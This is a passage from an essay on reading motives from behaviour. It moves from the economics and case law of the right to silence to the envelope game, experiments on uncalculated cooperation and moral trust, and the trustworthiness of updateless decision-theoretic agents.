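Seidmann and Stein compare this to the market for used cars. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they won't pay full price for any of them, and owners of good cars may not sell. An innocent suspect can't withdraw her story, because it is her only defence. She would benefit if suspects with false stories stayed silent. The state could try to deter them by punishing lies, but the penalty would have to exceed the one for the original crime. A right to silence is a milder method, since it gives them a reason to say nothing.

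Some invented figures show how a guilty suspect might choose. Suppose the police can disprove a false story half the time, which always leads to a conviction, and that jurors convict one in ten people whose story survives. If she lies, her chance of conviction is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55%

If jurors ignore silence and convict 40 per cent of silent suspects on the other evidence, a guilty suspect does better to say nothing. But if jurors treat silence as a sign of guilt and convict 80 per cent of them, she will lie. As more guilty suspects lie, jurors become warier of stories that nobody can confirm. Suppose they now convict 20 per cent of people whose story survives. A liar's chance of conviction rises to 60 per cent, still lower than the 80 per cent she would face if she stayed silent, and an innocent suspect who can't prove her story is twice as likely to go to prison as before.

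Seidmann and Stein find that the right to silence helps innocent suspects only when they can't prove their stories and the evidence against them is of middling strength. When the evidence is weak, they are in little danger anyway, and when it is very strong, the guilty prefer to confess. The benefit also depends on a demanding standard of proof, since guilty suspects would have to speak if the prosecution's unanswered evidence were always enough to convict them.

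### A jury that must not act on what it infers

Seidmann and Stein concede that if innocent suspects never stay silent, a silent suspect must be guilty. A jury that reasoned as Bob does would convict her.

The rule therefore has to bind the observer. Once a suspect has stayed silent, jurors could judge her case more accurately by counting her silence against her. But if they had a policy of doing so, guilty suspects would lie instead, and jurors would have worse evidence in other cases. The jurors, rather than the suspect who benefits, have to act updatelessly here, because they are in much the same position as someone whom Omega asks for $100 after the coin has landed tails.

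American law imposes such a policy on criminal juries. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that neither the prosecutor nor the judge may suggest to jurors that a defendant's failure to testify is evidence of guilt. In *Doyle v. Ohio* (1976), it protected an arrested suspect's silence after police have given her the standard warning about her rights. But Seidmann and Stein note that American courts allow adverse inferences from silence in civil cases and from silence before arrest.

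A suspect may also have to say that she is using the right. In *Salinas v. Texas* (2013), a man who had voluntarily gone to a police station answered questions about a murder until an officer asked whether his shotgun would match shells from the scene. He then fell silent, and prosecutors told the jury about his silence. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, and three of the justices reasoned that he had not expressly claimed his privilege against self-incrimination. He had made the same mistake as the woman in the *Glomarization FAQ* who answered every question except the one about her own offence.

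England allows more inferences. Section 34 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994 applies when a defendant relies on a fact at trial that she did not mention to the police. If she could reasonably have been expected to mention it, jurors may draw whatever inferences seem proper, such as that she made it up after the interview. The police must warn her of this before questioning her.

Section 34 therefore doesn't apply to a defendant who says nothing to the police and brings up no new facts at trial. Section 35, which lets jurors draw inferences from a defendant's failure to testify, conflicts more directly with *Griffin*. Under the same Act, a court can't convict someone on such an inference alone. Seidmann and Stein cite *Murray v. United Kingdom* (1996), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that drawing an adverse inference from silence did not breach the European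 Convention.

The English rule encourages suspects to give their stories early, when the police can still check them, an advantage that the simple version of the model leaves out. If the police expose most of the false stories, jurors may be able to trust the rest even if guilty suspects don't stay silent. But an innocent suspect whose story nobody can check still has the original problem, and the rule gives guilty suspects a reason to tell stories of that kind.

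### What suspects do

Most suspects talk to the police even in the United States. Seidmann and Stein cite one study in which 9.5 per cent of suspects claimed their right to silence and another in which about 21 per cent did. Bibas, a law professor and former prosecutor, objects that their theory predicts that rational suspects will stay silent, whereas roughly 80 to 90 per cent of suspects talk. He accuses them of dismissing this as irrational.

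They do attribute some of it to a failure to take remote risks seriously. A guilty suspect may underestimate the chance that the police will one day disprove her story. But they also give a reason that doesn't depend on error. Jurors may have to ignore her silence, but police and prosecutors don't and will probably take it as a sign of guilt, so she may speak to avoid making them more suspicious.

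Low rates of silence limit how much good the right can do. Suppose the 100 suspects in the example stayed silent at the rates in the two studies, and all the silent ones were guilty. Between 55 and 63 per cent of the denials would be true, compared with 50 per cent if nobody stayed silent. This calculation ignores confessions, which also remove guilty people from the group who deny the crime.

England's change in the law is a rough test of Seidmann and Stein's argument. Home Office researchers found that the share of suspects who refused some or all police questions fell from 23 per cent before the Act to 16 per cent afterwards, while the share who confessed stayed at about 55 per cent. So some suspects who would once have stayed silent seem to have talked without confessing, as Seidmann and Stein would expect. But the figures don't show how many of the new statements were lies, or whether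 jurors became less willing to believe innocent suspects.

In *The Effects of a Right to Silence* (2005), Seidmann developed the model further. He found that the right can reduce wrongful convictions of people who tell the truth, and may lower the overall conviction rate without changing the confession rate. He reports that the best data are inconsistent with competing models but not with his. This gives his model some support, but it doesn't show that jurors and suspects reason as the model assumes.

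Other economists reach different conclusions by changing the assumptions. Leshem argues that the right helps innocent suspects who use it themselves, because silence is safer than speaking. *The Miranda Right to Silence in Criminal Trial* (2005) finds that the right reduces wrongful convictions but also frees some guilty defendants. It also finds that the right changes how many people stay silent only if they are completely confident that the court will respect it, because otherwise the guilty prefer to claim innocence. Lang finds no effect on either rightful or wrongful convictions. *An economic theory of the Fifth Amendment* (Mialon, 2005) concludes that the right can make society better off only if juries are unduly biased against defendants. Seidmann and Stein have therefore shown that Bentham's argument has a gap, but not that the right helps many innocent people in practice.

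### When using the rule is optional

When every suspect has the right to silence, an observer can't infer anything about one suspect's motive from the fact that she has it, but can still ask why she used it. If only guilty suspects stay silent, silence proves guilt, even though innocent suspects have the same right.

The inference becomes weaker if innocent people also have reasons to stay silent. Seidmann and Stein discuss legal scholars who point out that an innocent defendant may not want to testify because prosecutors could then tell the jury about her past convictions, or because she is likely to seem confused. A lawyer may also give every client the same advice. Suppose lawyers tell all 100 suspects to say nothing, and 40 of the guilty and 20 of the innocent obey. Two thirds of the silent suspects are then guilty, whereas all of them would be if only the guilty stayed silent. The inference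 would disappear only if guilty and innocent suspects were equally likely to take the advice.

An observer can therefore learn least from a refusal when the person refusing has no choice. An American captain who won't discuss nuclear weapons is following orders that apply to every ship. An official who refuses to confirm that records exist has more discretion and so reveals more, unless the agency refuses all requests of that kind. A suspect has the most discretion, because she knows whether she is guilty and can decide after hearing the questions.

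The American rule against adverse inferences limits what a criminal jury may infer from a defendant's silence, but detectives, employers and neighbours can still draw their own conclusions. Silence would stop being evidence of guilt only if the law forbade every suspect to speak, and then innocent suspects couldn't explain themselves.

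## Cooperating without looking at the cost

When observers work out why someone is silent, the conclusion usually counts against her, but in other situations an agent benefits if others can see her motive. Suppose someone asks two colleagues to proofread a paper. One agrees at once, and the other first asks how many pages it has. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, observe that people trust the colleague who agrees at once more, and use a game to explain why.

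### The envelope game

Two players meet repeatedly. In each round, the first player receives a sealed envelope containing a note of what she would gain by *defecting* (betraying her partner). She can open the envelope or leave it sealed, and then she cooperates or defects. Her partner sees whether she opened it and what she did. He then either leaves, which ends the game, or stays, in which case another round follows with probability w.

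If she cooperates, she gets a and he gets b. If she defects, she gets c_L when the temptation is low and c_H when it is high. Both are more than a. He gets d, which is negative. The temptation is low with probability p, which is above one half. Hoffman and colleagues also assume that

pb + (1 − p)d < 0

so he would rather have no partner than one who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

Two strategies are in equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own. Suppose she always cooperates without looking, and he leaves if she looks. This is an equilibrium if

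a/(1 − w) ≥ p·c_L + (1 − p)·c_H

The left side is what she gets in total from a lasting relationship, and the right side is the average temptation. Suppose instead that she looks and always cooperates, and that he leaves only if she defects. This is an equilibrium if

a/(1 − w) ≥ c_H

so the relationship must now be worth more to her than the highest temptation. There is also always an equilibrium in which she always defects and he always leaves.

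For example, let cooperation be worth 1 a round to her and let the game continue with probability 0.9, which makes the relationship worth 10 in total. Let the temptation be 2 nine times in ten and 30 otherwise. The average temptation is 4.8, so cooperating without looking is an equilibrium. Looking and always cooperating is not, because a player who sees a 30 does better to take it. Her expected totals are:

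| Her policy | He leaves if she looks | He leaves only if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate without looking | 10 | 10 |
| Look and always cooperate | 1 | 10 |
| Look and defect only at 30 | 3.9 | 20.5 |
| Always defect | 4.8 | 4.8 |

If her partner tolerates looking, she has a reason to wait until the temptation is 30 and then defect. If he leaves whenever she looks, she can't choose to defect only when the temptation is high, so she has to weigh the relationship against the average temptation. With the other figures fixed, not looking is the only way to sustain cooperation when the high temptation is between 10 and 82. Below 10, she would resist it even if she saw it, and above 82, she would do better to defect without looking.

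Her looking does not itself hurt her partner, so he might not bother to react to it. Hoffman and colleagues reply that he does better to pay attention if there is even a small chance that she will look. They also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread by learning or evolution. Cooperating without looking could become established even when some partners tolerated looking, as long as enough did not. In the example, about 63 per cent of partners would have to leave a player who looks.

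### What a good record leaves open

Suppose the partner gains 1 from each round of cooperation and loses 20 from a betrayal. He then gains 10 in total from a player who always cooperates. He loses about 5.8 on average with a player who looks and defects at 30, even if he leaves after the first betrayal.

If he sees only whether she cooperates, he will have trouble telling which kind of player she is, because the kind who defects at 30 also cooperates nine times in ten. If he starts with even odds, five rounds of cooperation raise the probability that she would cooperate at 30 to only 63 per cent, and ten rounds to 74 per cent, so he may not know for certain until she defects.

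He learns much more from seeing her leave the envelope sealed. A player who doesn't know the temptation can't choose to defect only when it is 30, and she would lose on average by defecting blindly. He can therefore use her motive, but not her record, to predict how she will behave under temptations she has not yet faced. Hoffman and colleagues credit this idea to the biologist Robert Trivers, who thought people should distrust someone who makes amends out of calculation, because the same calculation may later lead that person to cheat.

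People can extend the inference from one issue to another. Hoffman and colleagues imagine a politician who opposed gay marriage until it became popular. Campaigners for women's rights have reason to distrust him too, even if he has always supported them, because he might stop when it suited him. Voters don't object to all calculation, though. They want a leader to consider how many people a war would kill, but not how it would affect his chances of re-election.

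Motive matters less when the stakes are small. A person can ignore whether his partner looks at the cost of cooperating if even the highest temptation is worth less to her than the relationship, or if her betrayals would harm him so little that he would still gain overall. For instance, he need not worry that a business partner is calculating if she could never gain enough from one deal to make up for losing the partnership.

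### Helping without checking the cost

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea in two experiments. Subjects first decided whether to help at a cost to themselves. Another participant then decided how much money to entrust to the subjects, who could return it or keep it. In one experiment, subjects could find out the exact cost before deciding whether to help. In the other, the researchers measured how long subjects deliberated.

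Subjects were more likely to help without calculating when the other participant could see how they decided. Those who helped without calculating were trusted more than those who calculated first, and they were also more trustworthy.

The effect of being watched suggests that some people avoid calculating the cost because they want to look trustworthy. If untrustworthy people could do this as easily as everyone else, observers would learn nothing from it. But Jordan and colleagues' subjects who helped without calculating still deserved more trust on average, so the less trustworthy subjects evidently didn't imitate them that well.

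*Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) repeated the test on a larger scale, with 1,306 pairs of participants in each of five online experiments. It again found that helpers who didn't check the cost were more trustworthy, but the evidence that observers trusted them more was mixed. This is a problem for the envelope game as an account of how people behave, because not looking benefits the helper only if enough partners respond to it.

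Engeler and Raihani also studied people who could pay to punish someone for cheating a third person. Punishers who didn't check the cost to themselves were no more trustworthy than those who did. Engeler and Raihani had pointed out beforehand that hesitation is harder to interpret here, because people may hesitate out of concern for the person they would punish. Punishing without calculating may still be useful to the punisher. Hoffman and colleagues describe anger as punishing without looking, since an angry person retaliates without considering the consequences for herself. Like pride, anger can deter a blackmailer who expects it.

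### Trust in people who follow rules

An observer seldom sees someone decide whether to open an envelope, but he may hear her say what she thinks is right. *Deontologists* hold that some acts are wrong even when they have good consequences, while *consequentialists* judge acts by their consequences. In a conversation published as Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman says a consequentialist seems less trustworthy because he might, in some circumstances, decide to break a rule when dealing with you. His colleague Molly Crockett adds that we can't see inside other people's heads, so we infer their trustworthiness from their moral judgments and decisions.

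Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, measured how a person's moral judgments affect how much others trust them. Participants read what another person had said about a moral dilemma, then decided how much of a small sum to entrust to that person, who could return some of it or keep it all. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large stranger into its path. Some participants read about a person who said that killing is just wrong, and others about a person who said that it is better to save five lives than one.

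Everett and colleagues then varied the dilemma. In one version, a switch drops the stranger through a trapdoor, so nobody has to push him. In another, a switch diverts the trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker instead of five. In the last, a trapped soldier begs his commander not to leave him to be tortured to death, and the commander can only prevent the torture by killing him.

| Dilemma | Participants | Sent to the person who judged the killing wrong | Sent to the person who judged it right |
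|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 219 | 63% | 40% |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% |
| Trapdoor | 101 | 67% | 56% |
| Diverted trolley | 122 | 53% | 59% |
| Trapped soldier | 145 | 51% | 64% |

The difference for the diverted trolley was not statistically significant. In a larger experiment with 740 participants, 70 per cent of those who read the footbridge dilemma preferred to play with the person who refused to push, but 64 per cent of those who read about the diverted trolley preferred the person who would divert it.

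People therefore don't simply trust whoever has the strictest rule. Everett and colleagues suggest that they look for respect for persons. Someone who refuses to push the stranger won't use him as a mere tool for saving others, and the commander who kills the soldier is doing what the soldier wants. In a further experiment with 454 participants, the soldier asked either to live or to die. Participants entrusted more money to people who would do as he asked, and the reasons those people gave made no detectable difference. Participants may have been judging how the person would treat someone at her mercy, a position they were about to be in themselves.

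FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, lists one replication of this work, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, which confirmed the main finding. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) argues that the preference has exceptions, as the diverted trolley and the soldier already suggested. Everett and colleagues also stress that they measured only how trustworthy people seemed. It is still an open question whether people who refuse to push the stranger are actually more likely to return the money.

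### The updateless agent as a deontologist

A partner who prefers people who don't calculate would find an updateless agent hard to classify. The agent's policy came from a calculation, but when it meets a temptation of 30, it follows that policy without recalculating, as someone with a firm moral rule would.

An agent may pay Omega because it cares about the world in which the coin landed heads, but an agent that cares only about the actual world can also pay. This second agent wants only to do the right thing in the actual world, and the right act is whichever one scores highest on a fixed formula. The formula still contains the original probabilities, but they no longer express what the agent believes. The agent knows it will never get the $10,000 and pays because paying is right, much as a deontologist keeps a promise that has become a burden.

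This picture of the agent doesn't change its choices. It fits only agents whose total utility is a probability-weighted sum of the utilities of separate worlds. Money can't tempt such an agent to break its rule, because following the rule already gives it everything it wants. The agent can't really be mugged, either. Omega can take its $100, but the agent ends up with more utility than if it had refused, because paying is the right act.

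The agent's motive can therefore differ from the motive behind its policy. Someone who builds an agent for profit will choose the formula he expects to earn the most, but the agent itself then cares only about acting rightly. When a person settles on a policy for herself, her earlier self is in the builder's position. A partner who wonders whether the agent will reconsider when it sees a 30 can rely on the agent's own motive, but to guess which action the formula gives at 30, he has to think about what the builder wanted.

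### When a partner should trust it

An updateless agent will not necessarily cooperate at 30. If its partner leaves only when it defects, its best policy in the example is to look and defect at 30, which is worth 20.5 instead of 10. It will then follow that policy strictly and betray him at 30. Before trusting the agent, the partner needs some reason to think that cooperating at 30 was the more profitable policy for it to choose.

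He gives the agent such a reason if he leaves whenever it looks. The agent then does best to keep the envelope sealed and cooperate, and he can trust it as long as he can see the envelope.

He also provides one if he can judge its policy before they start. Suppose he recognises an agent that would defect at 30 with probability r and refuses to play with it, and never turns away one that would cooperate. A policy of defecting at 30 is then worth 20.5(1 − r), so cooperating is better once r is above about 51 per cent. An agent that adopts the cooperative policy can safely open the envelope in front of him, because it will cooperate whatever the note says. Most people can't claim this, so they have to avoid looking. But a partner who can't judge the agent's policy and sees the open envelope can't tell the agent from an ordinary player who would defect at 30, so with him it should leave the envelope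 sealed too.

A sealed envelope is reassuring only if the agent doesn't already know what is inside. If it has heard privately that this round's temptation is low, it loses nothing by not looking. Hoffman and colleagues therefore assume that nobody can look while appearing not to. They argue that this is often realistic, since people reveal that they are looking by hesitating or asking questions. They also consider this assumption more realistic than the one in Frank's account of love, that people who are visibly in love are unable to defect later.

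The assumption fails if the agent leaves the envelope sealed only while its partner is watching. Suppose that he won't be able to see the envelope in later rounds, and that one in three of the players who have left it sealed so far would then look and defect at 30. His expected total from those rounds, counted from the first of them, is

2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 5.8 = 4.7

so he should still stay. He would do better, of course, with a partner who never looked because she cared about him.

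### Exceptions the partner cannot see

A player who never learns how large the temptation is can't make an exception when it is large. But an updateless agent's policy covers everything it might observe, including offers it did not ask for.

Suppose that in one round in a thousand, a rival privately offers the agent 1,000 to betray its partner. If the agent accepts this offer but leaves envelopes sealed and cooperates in all other rounds, its expected total rises from 10 to 19.8. It would betray its partner in only about one relationship in a hundred, so he is unlikely to learn of the exception from the agent's record or from other partners' reports. Learning that the agent would resist a temptation of 30 wouldn't reveal the exception either.

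Whether he should mind depends on how much the betrayal would hurt him. If he would lose 20, the exception only reduces his expected total from 10 to 9.7, so he should stay. If he would lose 2,000, his expected total falls to -9.9, so he should never have started.

The partner can't observe the exception, but he can infer it from the motive behind the policy. If the agent or its builder chose the policy for gain, he should expect an exception wherever a betrayal would bring a large gain and the chance of it would not have deterred him. The security guard who wanted only money made such exceptions. If the policy came from concern for the partner, a large offer gives the agent a reason to betray him only if the agent values what the offer would buy more than his interests.

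A partner may be right to refuse even a reasonable exception. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who share a flat and each clean it when they think it is their turn. This spares anyone who is ill or overworked, but it also lets a lazy flatmate claim to be overworked. A fixed rota removes that excuse, though it sometimes makes a sick person clean the bathroom.

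Their mathematical model compares a flexible rule, under which people who seem to have a good excuse keep others' trust, with a rigid rule, under which anyone who doesn't contribute loses it. Suppose that out of 100 people, 20 have a real excuse and don't contribute. Of these, 14 would repay someone who trusted them. Another 16 don't contribute and have no excuse, and none of them would repay. Trusting someone costs 1 and returns 2 if they repay, so it is worthwhile if at least half of those trusted would repay.

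If a quarter of the shirkers pass off a false excuse, 14 of the 24 people who seem to have a real excuse would repay, or 58 per cent, and observers can keep the flexible rule. If three quarters do, the share falls to 14 out of 32, or 44 per cent, and observers should stop accepting excuses. Lie-Panis and colleagues therefore expect flexible rules among friends and relatives, and for hardships that anyone can see, and rigid rules among strangers. They present no new data to test this.

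An updateless agent that expects to deal with strangers may therefore do best to give up even the exceptions its partners would accept if they knew the facts. It will then sometimes have to cooperate when it loses more than anyone else gains. If a partner could read its whole policy, the agent could keep the reasonable exceptions, because the partner would see that it had no others.
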